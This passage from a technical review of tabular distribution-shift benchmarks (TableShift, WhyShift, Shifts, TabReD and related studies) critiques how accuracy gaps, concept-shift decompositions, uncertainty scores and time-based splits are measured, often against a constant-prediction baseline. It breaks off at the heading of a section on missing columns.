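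The constant prediction loses accuracy in all 15 TableShift tasks, by 12.4 points on average, compared with 8.4 points for the tuned tree models. The outcome is more common in the OOD population in the 13 tasks where most training cases are negative, and less common in the other two, voting and ASSISTments. The search for splits that lower tree models' accuracy helps to explain this pattern, because a split that moves the prevalence in the opposite direction tends to raise accuracy.

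If the models also flagged almost nobody in the sepsis task, their similar accuracy at the two hospitals would mean only that sepsis was about equally common in both. The models could have become much worse at ranking patients without any change in accuracy.

The TableShift paper's regression of OOD accuracy on ID accuracy and the change in prevalence has the same weakness. For a constant prediction, OOD accuracy equals ID accuracy minus the size of the change in prevalence, so most of the relationship would appear even if no model had learned anything. Of the 237 pairs of accuracies that Gardner and colleagues publish, 60 are identical to the constant prediction's.

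In a regression on the constant prediction alone, with one pair of accuracies for each of the 15 tasks, ID accuracy and the squared change in prevalence explain 98% of the variance in OOD accuracy around its mean, compared with about 85% for the real models. (The values for diabetes and hypertension appear to be swapped in the paper's list of squared changes. The calculation for the constant computes the changes from the prevalences themselves.) The constant's ID and OOD accuracies have a correlation of 0.84, slightly above the 0.81 that Gardner and colleagues found across all their models.

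The pooled correlation is poor evidence that models with higher ID accuracy tend to do better elsewhere, since a rule that uses no features produces the same correlation. The tendency may still exist, as it clearly did on College Scorecard.

There is still a case for keeping the natural prevalences. Gardner and colleagues kept them deliberately, and contrast TableShift with an earlier tabular benchmark that balances its outcomes. Balancing would hold a constant prediction's accuracy at 50%, but it would also remove shifts in prevalence, which users face in practice. A benchmark can keep the natural prevalences and report the constant prediction's accuracy and a ranking measure next to each model's accuracy.

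### Three of the tasks scored by AUROC

In July 2026, Loza and colleagues tested nine tabular foundation models on HELOC, childhood lead and voting. They used AUROC because several of the datasets have unbalanced outcomes. They gave the models TableShift's training rows as labelled examples and kept the default settings. They ran each test with five random seeds.

The models lost the most AUROC on childhood lead, less on HELOC and the least on voting. By accuracy, the first two are the other way round:

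| Task | Accuracy gap of a tuned tree model (points) | Accuracy gap of the constant (points) | Loss of AUROC in foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | −22.6 | −31.4 | Middle |
| Childhood lead | −5.1 | −5.1 | Largest |
| Voting | −2.6 | −5.0 | Smallest |

The change of order makes sense. The prevalence more than doubles on HELOC, which greatly lowers the accuracy of a model that mostly predicts "no" but need not affect how well it ranks applicants. On childhood lead, the methods flagged almost no children in either population, so a decline in ranking could not show up in accuracy. However, one set of results comes from tree models and the other from foundation models, so part of the reversal may be due to the models rather than the metric. Running boosted trees under the same conditions would have settled this, but Loza and colleagues did not do so.

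The order by AUROC is also statistically weak. About 43 children in the ID test set for childhood lead have a high lead level, and the ID test set for HELOC has 278 applicants. With so few cases, an AUROC around 0.75 has an error of about 0.04 by a standard approximation, while the largest loss in the study is 0.060. Repeating a test with five seeds doesn't reduce this error, because the children and applicants stay the same. The nine models aren't independent confirmations either, since an unusual set of test cases would affect them all.

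The voting task is hard to compare across the two studies because their samples differ, although both draw on the same series of American election surveys. Loza and colleagues trained on 37,548 people and tested on 23,103 from the South, whereas TableShift has 4,159 for training and 2,772 for testing. Two of the nine models, TabFM and LimiX, have no voting results because they would have needed too much computation.

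Loza and colleagues write that their results agree with TableShift's and reinforce the importance of label shift, but their results don't support that conclusion. They describe HELOC as the label-shift task and childhood lead as a socioeconomic shift, and the largest losses were on childhood lead, so label shift was not the most harmful kind in their study. They also report that every model did worse on OOD data, but elsewhere mention models whose AUROC rose slightly.

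Their comparison of pretraining data has a more basic problem because it relies on unreliable labels. They label models as pretrained on real tables, synthetic tables or a mixture, and find mean AUROC losses of about 0.019, 0.012 and 0.015 respectively. The real-data group includes TabFM, which they describe elsewhere as trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets, and four versions of TabPFN, which Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026) describe in *TABMF* as pretrained on synthetic data. The comparison therefore can't show whether pretraining on real data makes a model more or less robust. The averages also cover different tasks, because TabFM and LimiX lack results for voting, where losses were smallest.

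The study does report practical limits on running the models. Mitra, one of the nine models, accepts at most 10,000 training rows, fewer than the 11,807 in the childhood lead task. On a graphics card with 47 GB of memory, LimiX could process that task only in pieces and with a sample of the training rows. A hospital with ordinary hardware might not be able to run some of these models on its own records.

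### Accuracy drops as a measure of severity

Other researchers have begun to use TableShift's accuracy gaps as a measure of how serious a shift is. TabMF, which Kamel and colleagues published in October 2026, turns a whole labelled table into a single vector, a list of numbers that represents the dataset. It starts from a tabular foundation model and trains it further on synthetic tables:

1. Take a synthetic table and make two altered versions of it, with different rows and columns and some added noise.
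2. Compute a vector for each version.
3. Adjust the model so that versions of the same table get similar vectors and versions of different tables get dissimilar ones.

Kamel and colleagues then computed vectors for the ID and OOD test data of nine TableShift tasks, using up to 8,192 rows from each set. They checked whether the distance between the two vectors was larger for tasks with a larger average accuracy drop across TableShift's methods. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if distance and accuracy drop rank the tasks identically, was 0.933 and 0.917 for the two versions of TabMF. It was 0.850 for the best alternative, a foundation model without the extra training, and 0.733 for a set of conventional dataset statistics. Kamel and colleagues conclude that the vectors can be unaffected by irrelevant changes to a table while remaining sensitive to shifts that matter, but they caution that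 nine tasks are too few to show that one method is better than another.

Ranking the nine tasks by the size of the difference between ID and OOD prevalence is much simpler and does about as well. Its Spearman correlation with the same accuracy drops is about 0.9, though the exact value depends on rounding because readmission and income changed by almost the same amount. TabMF receives the outcomes along with the features, so its vectors could also reflect the change in prevalence. The test can't distinguish a method that detects damage to a model from one that in effect counts positive cases.

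The nine tasks exclude childhood lead, sepsis and both ICU tasks, so the medical tasks on which most methods matched the constant prediction don't affect the result. HELOC is included, and its average accuracy drop of 28.3 points makes it the second most severe shift of the nine. Two thirds of the methods in that average had exactly the same accuracies as the constant prediction.

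## WhyShift: when the link between features and outcome changes

A model's accuracy can fall in a new population because more people there have outcomes that are hard for the model to predict, or because people with the same features now have different outcomes. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces the WhyShift benchmark to distinguish these causes, and concludes that the second, a change in p(y|x) called concept shift, is the most common kind of shift in tabular data. The remedy depends on the cause. Under concept shift, a model that gives the right risks in one population must give some wrong ones in the other, unless someone adds a feature that explains the difference.

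WhyShift uses five datasets. Three come from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. Their outcomes are whether a person earns at least $50,000, whether someone aged 18 to 35 lives at the same address as a year earlier, and whether a person with a low income has public health insurance. The outcomes in the other two are whether a taxi ride lasts over 30 minutes and whether an accident causes a long delay. Liu and colleagues made 22 settings from these data, each with one training population and up to 50 test populations, mostly US states. They compared 22 methods, including boosted trees, group DRO and methods that rebalance the outcomes, and tested over 86,000 model configurations. They list the lack of medical data as a limitation.

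They chose to compare places instead of demographic groups after calculating a quantity called relative regret:

relative regret = (model's error in the new population / lowest error that the same kind of model could reach there) − 1.

If a model is wrong in 15% of cases, and one trained for the new population would be wrong in 10%, the relative regret is 50%. The measure distinguishes a population that is hard to predict from one for which the model has learned the wrong rule. Relative regret was small between demographic groups in popular datasets, for example when a model trained on white men predicted the incomes of non-white women. It was larger for most of the geographic shifts that Liu and colleagues selected.

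### Splitting a drop in accuracy

To divide a drop between features and concept shift, Liu and colleagues use DISDE, a method that Cai and colleagues published the same year. Nobody can compare outcomes for a kind of person who exists in only one of the two populations. DISDE therefore compares them on a shared distribution of features:

s(x) is proportional to p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p(x) and q(x) describe how common the features x are in the training and the new population. If either is close to zero, so is s(x). The calculation then goes as follows:

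1. Pool the cases from both populations and train a classifier to guess from the features which population a case came from.
2. Use its probabilities to weight the cases, so that those typical of only one population count for little. The two weighted samples now have the same features on average, but each keeps its own outcomes.
3. Measure the original model's error on both original samples and both weighted samples.
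4. Attribute the difference between the two weighted samples to concept shift, and the rest of the drop to the features.

In a constructed example, a model predicts income for office workers and farm workers. Its error rate for office workers is 10% in both the training population and the new one, but its error rate for farm workers rises from 20% to 30%.

| Mix of office / farm workers | Outcomes from | Model's error |
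|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% (training population) | Training population | 12% |
| 50% / 50% (shared) | Training population | 15% |
| 50% / 50% (shared) | New population | 20% |
| 20% / 80% (new population) | New population | 26% |

The error rises by 14 points. Only the outcomes change between the second row and the third, so concept shift accounts for 5 of those points. The other two steps change only the mix of workers and account for the remaining 9.

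The split depends on which shared distribution is used to compare the outcomes. With the new population's own mix, concept shift would account for 8 of the 14 points. Liu and colleagues note that in practice this choice has little effect on the qualitative conclusions. DISDE also measures the change in one model's error, not the change in p(y|x) itself. If the outcomes change so that the model does worse on some people and better on others, the two effects can cancel out.

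Liu and colleagues also created a shift with a known cause. They resampled Californians so that most of the training cases were young and most of the test cases were older. Age is one of the model's features, so resampling by age can't change p(y|x). Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and DISDE correctly attributed 0% of the drop to concept shift.

Among pairs of populations with natural shifts and a drop of more than eight points, concept shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%. The main text reports 169 such pairs, but that is the number of all pairs in the settings concerned, including those with small drops. Neither percentage is possible with 169 pairs, and the smallest number that gives both is 47. The introduction instead gives 80%, which matches the count for drops above five points across all 22 settings (280 of 350 pairs). That count can't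 be exactly right either, because one row lists 31 test states when there are only 13.

These errors don't undermine the main finding, but its scope is narrower than "tabular data" suggests. Most of the pairs train on one US state and test on another, using a single survey. Changes in the features account for most of the performance drop in both settings that train on data from 2010 and test on later years, and in three of the four traffic accident settings.

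### From California to Puerto Rico

The paper's main example is an XGBoost model trained on data from 20,000 Californians to predict who earns at least $50,000. Its accuracy is 81.4% in California and 71.8% in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues attribute 89% of the drop to concept shift.

They then looked for the people whose outcomes had changed most:

1. Weight the cases from both places to the shared distribution, as before.
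2. Train one model on the Californian outcomes and another on the Puerto Rican outcomes.
3. Calculate how far the two models' predictions differ for each person.
4. Train a small decision tree to predict that difference from the features. Each branch of the tree ends in a group that a few conditions describe.

The tree picked out college-educated women aged 31 or over who work about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. For five kinds of model, adding 250 people from this group to the training data improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random Puerto Ricans. This suggests an efficient way to collect data, but finding the group also takes labelled cases. Liu and colleagues had 4,000 cases from after the hypothetical deployment, 16 times as many as they then added.

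These occupations depend on communication, and most Puerto Ricans speak Spanish, so Liu and colleagues thought a missing feature might be how well a person speaks English. They added this feature from the census survey, and the model's accuracy was then 81.5% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, which removed most of the gap. All 22 methods improved. The extra feature made no significant difference in South Dakota, where the language is the same as in California. Liu and colleagues suggest that missing features are the usual reason for concept shift in tables, whereas a photograph normally contains most of the information needed to label it.

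However, the constant prediction does better than any of these models. The paper's descriptive statistics show that 58.9% of the Californians and 89.4% of the Puerto Ricans earn less than $50,000. Predicting a low income for everyone would therefore be right about 89.4% of Puerto Ricans, while the best of the 22 methods reaches 73.6% without the language feature, and XGBoost reaches 79.7% with it. The constant's shift gap in accuracy is +30.5 points. (Liu and colleagues don't make this comparison.)

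Only 10.6% of Puerto Ricans have high incomes, but the original XGBoost model misclassifies 28% of the population, so it must overestimate the incomes of at least 17 in every 100 people there. The results of two rebalancing methods are consistent with this. They give high and low incomes equal weight in training, which encourages a model to predict more high incomes, and their accuracy in Puerto Rico is only 64.9% and 65.9%.

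Some of this concept shift may simply be a change in prevalence. DISDE has no separate category for strict label shift, which also changes p(y|x). With prevalences of 41.1% in California and 10.6% in Puerto Rico, the correction for strict label shift multiplies everyone's odds of a high income by about 0.17. The correction makes the largest difference for someone with a 71% chance of a high income in California, who would have a 29% chance in Puerto Rico. College-educated professionals may well have had roughly a 71% chance in California, so the tree could have picked them out even if only the prevalence had changed.

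A similar doubt applies to the language feature. If Californians who speak little English tend to earn less, a model with this feature will predict lower incomes for many Puerto Ricans. That would improve accuracy in a place where few people earn $50,000, whether or not English affects anyone's pay there. Liu and colleagues call the case study a heuristic vignette and claim only that language may be one cause. One could separate the explanations by applying the prevalence correction to the original model and measuring how much of the gap remains.

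### When accuracy at home stops being a guide

WhyShift examines the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy separately for each shift, whereas TableShift pools its tasks. For each of seven shifts, Liu and colleagues plotted ID against OOD accuracy for all the methods, with up to 200 configurations per method, and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line explains.

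| Shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Same address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
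| Income, younger to older (resampled) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

The line fits well in the two cases where changes in the features dominate and poorly in the other five. Liu and colleagues conclude that "accuracy on the line", a pattern in which OOD accuracy rises steadily with ID accuracy, fails under concept shift. The table supports this only roughly. The taxi shift is entirely concept shift but has a higher R² than the accident shift, which is 60% concept shift. One of the two good fits comes from the artificial shift.

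Still, choosing a model by ID accuracy would sometimes have been a mistake. On the accident data, LightGBM has an accuracy of 86.6% in California and 65.4% in Oregon, while logistic regression has 82.3% and 67.7%. On the address data, random forests lead in Mississippi with 80.2% but fall to 72.0% in Hawaii, while χ²-DORO, a robust training method, rises from 76.3% to 78.6%. Its accuracy in Hawaii hardly varied across ten results, which suggests that it made the same prediction for almost everyone. If so, this may be another case where a constant prediction does best.

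ID accuracy can still be useful when R² is low, because these plots include many badly tuned models that nobody would deploy. After tuning on ID data, tree ensembles ranked in the top three of five method families in six of the seven shifts. They lost about as much accuracy as other methods, so their advantage seems to come from fitting the training population better. Robust training methods performed less predictably, and their results varied greatly with their settings. For the shift to Puerto Rico, choosing settings using a small labelled sample from there considerably improved both robust methods and tree ensembles. TableShift's rules exclude such a sample, but users can sometimes get one.

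### Why TableShift found no effect of concept shift

Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between their measure of concept shift and the accuracy gap, which seems to contradict WhyShift. The reason is probably their measure. It appears to compare a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on the inputs of the two populations, without using the outcomes. Such a comparison can't isolate a change in p(y|x). If two populations had identical features but opposite outcomes, the activations would be identical and the measure would be zero, even though p(y|x) had changed completely. A change in the features alone could also make the measure large. Gardner and colleagues describe their attempt to separate the kinds of shift as exploratory, and their null result is weak evidence about concept shift either way.

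The benchmarks also classify shifts differently. TableShift relates performance gaps to the change in prevalence, while WhyShift counts everything other than a change in features as concept shift. The move from California to Puerto Rico would count as a large label shift in TableShift and as a concept shift in WhyShift. Both descriptions are correct, but they suggest different remedies. If the shift is strictly a label shift, the new prevalence is enough to correct the predicted risks. Otherwise, the correction requires labelled cases from the new population or a feature that accounts for the difference.

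### Do causes transfer better?

Another response to concept shift is to use only features that cause the outcome, in the hope that causes work the same way everywhere. Other features, such as a symptom or a postcode, may predict the outcome in one place for reasons that don't hold in another. Nastl and Hardt tested this approach on 16 tabular prediction tasks in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024). For each task, they compared models restricted to features that plausibly influence the outcome with models that used every feature. The models with all the features were more accurate in both the training population and the new one. Restricting the features didn't reduce the drop in accuracy between the two populations either.

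The example of Puerto Rico suggests why this can happen. Education and occupation are plausible causes of income, but a model restricted to such features would still lack whatever else differs between the two places. Causal features guarantee a stable p(y|x) only if no important cause is missing and the causes have the same effect in both populations. Researchers can rarely be sure of both when they use surveys or hospital records. The theory behind causal prediction also mainly concerns protection against extreme changes in the non-causal features, and a test on naturally occurring shifts may include few of these. Still, the result is a good reason not to discard features when the only goal is accurate prediction in another state.

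### Adapting a foundation model to a new mix of groups

Concept shift is easier to prepare for when only the sizes of known groups change. Suppose the groups are married and unmarried people with high and low incomes. If the sizes of these four groups change, the chance that a married person has a high income changes, and so does p(y|x), but the training data already includes every group in the new population. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, from October 2026, simulates an extreme case in which two of four groups make up 90% of the training data, while all four are equally common in the test data. The foundation model TabPFN averages about 66% accuracy across the four groups but 31% in the worst one.

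The paper's method, DR-TFM, adapts TabPFN without anyone having to say which group each case belongs to. Its main version works like this:

1. TabPFN turns each training case into a list of numbers. A clustering program sorts these lists into similar groups, separately for each outcome.
2. Most of the training cases serve as labelled examples, and the rest are for measuring the loss.
3. To predict a case, TabPFN gives each labelled example a weight. The probability of an outcome is the total weight of the examples that have it.
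4. A small network inside the model influences these weights. DR-TFM retrains only this network, using group DRO on the estimated groups.

The retraining changes 8,320 parameters, about 0.016% of the model. For cases from small groups in the simulation, it raised the median weight on examples from the same group from 0.23 to 0.56. A second version replaces the estimated groups with mixtures of predictions that TabPFN makes from different parts of the training data.

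The table shows mean accuracy over the groups, followed by accuracy in the worst group, in percent.

| Test | TabPFN | DR-TFM, groups | DR-TFM, mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five datasets | 73.8 / 47.9 | 79.3 / 72.6 | 79.1 / 69.3 |
| Income, average within three states | 79.6 / 66.8 | 79.2 / 71.1 | 80.0 / 71.2 |
| Income, within Massachusetts | 83.0 / 77.0 | 80.0 / 70.9 | 81.2 / 72.8 |
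| Income, average of three moves between states | 78.2 / 64.2 | 78.5 / 68.3 | 79.2 / 71.9 |
| Income, Massachusetts to Michigan | 79.7 / 71.9 | 78.7 / 66.4 | 78.8 / 70.5 |

The gain of almost 25 points on the five datasets is less impressive than it looks, partly because the training and test cases come from the same data. It measures improvement for neglected groups within one population, not performance in a new population. The evaluation groups also combine an attribute, such as sex, with the outcome itself. If an outcome is rare, the worst group will often be people who have it, and accuracy within that group is the same as sensitivity. On data about credit card default, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.1% to 60.4%. Lowering the decision threshold can also raise sensitivity, but it produces more false positives. None of the 30 methods in the comparison simply lowers TabPFN's threshold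 until it predicts both outcomes about equally well, so it isn't clear how much the retraining adds.

The mean in the table also differs from ordinary accuracy because it weights all four groups equally, however small they are. In online shopping data, where about 85% of visits end without a purchase, buyers and non-buyers each contribute half of the mean. A model can therefore improve this mean while making more mistakes overall.

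The moves between states are a better test of shift, and the worst-group gains there are much smaller. Both versions of DR-TFM do worse than unmodified TabPFN within Massachusetts and on the move from Massachusetts to Michigan. Plain XGBoost has a higher worst-group accuracy than either version in both cases, at 76.4% within Massachusetts and 72.0% in Michigan. Performance on the move to Michigan recovers when the true groups replace the estimated ones, so the estimated groups may not match those in the evaluation. On the five datasets, average worst-group accuracy falls from 72.6% with two clusters per outcome to 61.4% with eight.

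## Shifts, TabReD and TabFSBench: uncertainty, time and missing columns

TableShift and WhyShift mainly measure how often a model is right in a new population. Three other suites address questions a user may also have: Shifts covers which predictions to distrust, TabReD covers how the model will do on next year's data, and TabFSBench covers what happens when one of its inputs disappears.

### Forecasting weather in unfamiliar climates

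*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) starts from the view that no model can be robust to every shift, so a model should report high uncertainty where it is likely to be wrong, allowing a person to take over. The suite covers translation, vehicle motion and weather, but only the weather task is tabular.

The weather data come from the forecasting service of Yandex, a Russian technology company. Each of the 10 million rows describes one place at one time between September 2018 and September 2019. The 123 features include the outputs of three physical weather models, the height of the sun and the altitude. The two outcomes to predict are the air temperature and one of nine classes of cloud and precipitation.

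Malinin and colleagues trained models on 3.1 million rows from tropical, dry and mild temperate climates, from September to 8 April. The in-distribution test set covers the same climates and months. The out-of-distribution test set covers snow and polar climates from 14 May to 8 July, so climate and season change together.

Their main model is an ensemble that combines the predictions of ten CatBoost models trained with different random seeds. Its root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) rises from 1.52°C on ID data to 2.37°C on OOD data. On the precipitation task, its accuracy falls from 68.2% to 46.7%, a shift gap of −21.5 points. Unlike Gardner and colleagues, Malinin and colleagues also report the accuracy of a constant prediction, which falls from 37.9% to 30.0%. The ensemble's lead over the constant prediction shrinks from 30 points to 17.

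They then added some of the missing kinds of weather to the training data and tested on the same OOD rows:

| Training data | OOD error in temperature (RMSE, °C) | OOD accuracy for precipitation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.37 | 46.7% |
| With the missing climates | 2.26 | 50.4% |
| With the missing months | 2.16 | 50.2% |
| With both | 2.04 | 53.0% |

Malinin and colleagues call the last setting "no shift". If that label is right, the shift accounts for only about 6 of the 21.5 points, and most of the rest reflects weather that is harder to classify even for a model trained on it. The gap alone would suggest a much bigger problem with the model.

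FT-Transformer, the best neural network in TableShift, was more robust here than boosted trees. An ensemble of FT-Transformers had almost the same ID error in temperature as the CatBoost ensemble (1.51°C) but a lower OOD error (2.24°C).

### How the error-retention curve works

Malinin and colleagues score error and uncertainty together with an error-retention curve. It imitates a system in which a model passes its least certain cases to an expert who is always right:

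1. Sort the cases by the model's stated uncertainty, highest first.
2. Calculate the average error when the model predicts every case. This is the point at 100% retention.
3. Replace the most uncertain prediction with the true answer, so that its error becomes zero, and calculate the average over all cases again.
4. Repeat with the next most uncertain case until none of the model's predictions are left.
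5. Measure the area under the curve, called R-AUC. Lower is better.

For the temperature task, the error is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. In a constructed example, a model makes five forecasts and gives each a standard deviation, which describes how far off the forecast is likely to be. The squared errors sum to 30, so the mean squared error over all five forecasts is 30/5 = 6.

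| Forecast | Stated standard deviation (°C) | Actual error (°C) | Squared error | Mean squared error after replacing this forecast and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 4 | 16 | 2.8 |
| B | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| C | 1.8 | 3 | 9 | 0.8 |
| D | 1.2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 1.84. The best possible order replaces C and D before B and gives an area of 1.40. On average, a random order lowers the error in a straight line from 6 to 0, which gives an area of 3. The model's area falls between these two, so its uncertainties are informative but imperfect.

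Dividing every standard deviation by ten keeps the order A, B, C, D, E, so the curve and its area stay the same, but the uncertainties are now far too small. An interval of two standard deviations either side of a forecast should contain the outcome about 95% of the time. With the original values, all five intervals contain it. After the division, only E's does, so coverage falls from 100% to 20% with no change in the score.

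The same is true of classification, where Malinin and colleagues measure an ensemble's uncertainty by the probability it gives to the most likely class. Only the order of these probabilities matters, so a model that is right 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 99% can have the same R-AUC as one that gives 70% for the same cases.

R-AUC detects some kinds of overconfidence. Malinin and colleagues rank ID and OOD cases together, so a model that is overconfident only on the OOD cases gets a worse score because their large errors rank too low. The score can't detect a model whose uncertainties are too small by the same factor everywhere.

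The paper's second curve has the same limitation, because it also depends only on how forecasts rank by uncertainty. It counts a temperature forecast as acceptable if it is within 1°C of the truth, and uses F1 to measure how well low uncertainty picks out acceptable forecasts. F1 combines the share of selected forecasts that are acceptable with the share of acceptable forecasts that are selected.

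### What the retention scores show

R-AUC combines error and uncertainty in one number, which makes it hard to tell which of them improved. On the full weather test set, a single CatBoost model has an RMSE of 2.16°C and the ensemble has 2.00°C, a 14% reduction in squared error. R-AUC falls by 42%, from 2.320 to 1.335, so most of the improvement must come from uncertainty estimates that rank the predictions better by error.

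The published figures can also be compared with a random ordering of the forecasts, which gives an area of half the mean squared error. For the single model this is 2.16²/2, or 2.33, almost exactly the area it achieved. Its uncertainties were therefore about as useful as a random ordering, at least for reducing squared error. This would not be clear from its R-AUC alone. The ensemble's area is a third below its random value of 2.00.

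The area also averages over every possible workload for the expert, from checking nothing to checking everything. In the constructed example, an expert who can check only one forecast in five would check A, which is the best choice, so mistakes further down the order wouldn't matter. Malinin and colleagues address this by also reporting F1 when the model keeps 95% of the cases, assuming that a user can't reject more than 5%.

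The ensemble's total uncertainty, which combines the noise that each model predicts with the disagreement between the models, was best at identifying bad temperature forecasts. Measures of disagreement alone were better at identifying rows from the OOD set, with an AUROC of up to 0.80, compared with 0.66 for total uncertainty. The two tasks differ because a row can come from an unfamiliar climate and still be easy to forecast.

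### A ship's engine and a simulated copy

The next version of the suite has another tabular regression task, meaning one that predicts a quantity. Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Shifts 2.0*, use four years of minute-by-minute sensor data from a merchant ship to predict the power its main engine needs. The features include the ship's speed, its depth in the water, the weather and the time since its last cleaning in dry dock. (The version's other new task, finding multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, uses images.)

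Shifts splits its ship data by wind speed and time. Wind speed is a proxy for unmeasured sea conditions, and time captures changes such as sensor drift and marine growth on the hull.

Shifts also includes a synthetic copy of the data, which keeps the real features but replaces the measured power with the output of a physics model. In that model, power depends only on the features, so p(y|x) can't change between the training and test data. The copy therefore has only covariate shift, whereas the real data can also have concept shift.

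| Ensemble | Synthetic power, ID → OOD (RMSE, kW) | Real power, ID → OOD (RMSE, kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Variational neural networks | 1,069 → 1,104 | 1,243 → 1,895 |
| Plain neural networks | 1,076 → 1,099 | 1,264 → 1,928 |
| Symbolic model from the company DeepSea | 1,117 → 1,133 | 1,393 → 2,341 |

For the best ensemble on real data, the error rises by 3% with synthetic power and by 52% with real power, although the features are the same. This suggests that the unfamiliar wind and dates do little harm by themselves, and that most of the added error comes from something the features leave out. It fits Liu and colleagues' view that missing features cause concept shift in tabular data. However, a real ship may also behave in more complicated ways in high winds than the physics model does, which would make covariate shift itself more harmful in the real data.

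The physics model can also calculate the right answer for conditions that the ship rarely met. Malinin and colleagues used it to create 2.5 million cases with every feature drawn evenly from its range. The symbolic model, which was worst on the real data, had the lowest error on these cases, at 1,204 kW compared with 1,427 kW for the plain neural networks. The neural networks still had the better R-AUC (4.20 against 4.41, in units of 100,000 kW²) because their uncertainty estimates identified their worst errors, so they are the better choice only if somebody can check the uncertain cases.

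Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't test whether anyone can use a model's uncertainty estimates to reduce risk. They give the example of a ship that runs out of fuel at sea because a model underestimated how much it needed. A captain deciding how much fuel to load needs a limit that consumption will rarely exceed, and knowing which forecasts are least certain doesn't provide one.

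A related suite, *Wild-Tab* (2023), tests domain generalization methods on three large tabular regression datasets, apparently the Shifts weather data and the two versions of the ship data.

### An audit of older benchmarks

The weather task combines a change of season with a change of climate. Many deployed models face slower change, as customers, prices and habits drift from month to month. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) examined 100 datasets from earlier tabular benchmarks, including TableShift, and found that few can test for such gradual change.

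TabReD classifies 53 of the datasets without other problems as possibly containing drift, but only 15 have the timestamps needed to split them by time. Eight of the 15 come from TableShift, including diabetes, hypertension and childhood lead, but TableShift's splits don't use the dates.

The audit also found 11 datasets with leaks, which give a model information during testing that it wouldn't have in real use. Some leaks are plain mistakes. In one dataset, the task is to predict one of four measured times for a computer calculation, but the features include the other three. Other leaks result from splitting rows at random. One dataset about Facebook comments contains the same posts at several points in time, so a random split puts near-copies of test rows in the training data. With a random split of a dataset about Australian electricity prices, models that look up similar training rows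 can approach 100% accuracy.

One of the 11 is the in-domain part of the Shifts weather data, because its training and test rows come from the same months. A model can therefore learn from a measurement taken shortly after the one it has to predict. If this lowers the ID error but not the OOD error, the leak causes part of the shift gap in the weather task. The audit found no leaks in TableShift.

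Another 13 datasets are synthetic or have no traceable source, and 25 aren't really tabular, including some that are images stored as rows of numbers.

### Random splits and splits by time

TabReD has eight datasets, none of them medical. All are split by time, and each has between 103 and 986 features. Four come from public competitions on house prices, home insurance, discount offers and loan defaults. The other four come from working systems at a technology company and cover restaurant cooking times, grocery deliveries, driving times and the weather.

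In their preprint, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) tested how splitting the data by time rather than at random affects results. The datasets they used differ in size from the final versions. For each dataset, they took three windows of time and trained on the earlier rows of each to predict the later ones. They then shuffled the rows and repeated the test with training and test sets of the same sizes. They compared XGBoost, a plain MLP, an MLP that first expands each number into a list of numbers, and TabR, a neural network that looks up similar training rows.

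On most of the datasets, XGBoost's lead over the MLPs was smaller with time-based splits than with random ones. TabR beat the plain MLP on cooking times and home insurance with random splits, but was slightly behind on both in the main results, which use time-based splits. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that boosted trees may be less robust to drift, and may do better on random splits by exploiting leaks. TabR could also exploit a leak, because a random split lets it look up orders that the same restaurant prepared on the same evening.

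Despite these changes in ranking, boosted trees still rank near the top under drift. Across all eight datasets with time-based splits, XGBoost has an average rank of 2.9, LightGBM 3.1 and CatBoost 3.4, compared with 3.8 for the MLP with expanded numbers, 5.0 for the plain MLP and 6.0 for TabR. Only an ensemble of MLPs with expanded numbers does better than the boosted trees, at 2.4. These ranks vary by about 1.5 between datasets.

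Many of the differences behind the ranks are also tiny. On cooking times, the best of the 18 methods has an RMSE of 0.4806 and the worst 0.4884 on a logarithmic scale, a difference of 1.6%. Besides time, TabReD differs from older benchmarks in its large number of features. In the final paper, Rubachev and colleagues report that this also hurts methods that look up similar rows.

A model's error over time is an unreliable guide to drift. Rubachev and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble of MLPs as a rough measure of how unfamiliar the data had become. On home insurance and house prices, disagreement and errors both increased over time. On loan defaults, the model seemed to improve as the data shifted, which can happen when later cases are easier to predict. A bank that monitored only the error rate would have seen no reason to retrain, although a model trained on recent loans might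 have done even better.

### Training for gradual drift

Rubachev and colleagues tried two methods that use the dates in the training set to prepare a model for later data, which should help if the data drift steadily. Neither improved on the plain MLP overall. DeepCORAL divided the training period into nine parts, treated them as separate populations, and trained a network to represent them similarly. Deep feature reweighting retrained the last layer of an MLP on the most recent 20% of the training rows. The domain generalization methods in TableShift similarly failed to improve on ordinary training.

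Drift also makes it harder to choose a model's settings. Suppose a company has data up to December. If it holds back October to December to choose the settings, the model never trains on the rows that most resemble next year's. If it holds back random rows instead, the model trains on recent data, but the validation score may be too optimistic.

*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) examines ways to split the data by time and proposes a new training procedure and a temporal embedding, which represents each row's timestamp in a form that existing networks can use. The model receives no information about the test period, so the approach doesn't depend on collecting new data after deployment. However, a model can learn from dates only what has happened before, which helps with seasonal patterns that will probably return but not with a new law or competitor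 that has no precedent in the training data.

### When a column disappears

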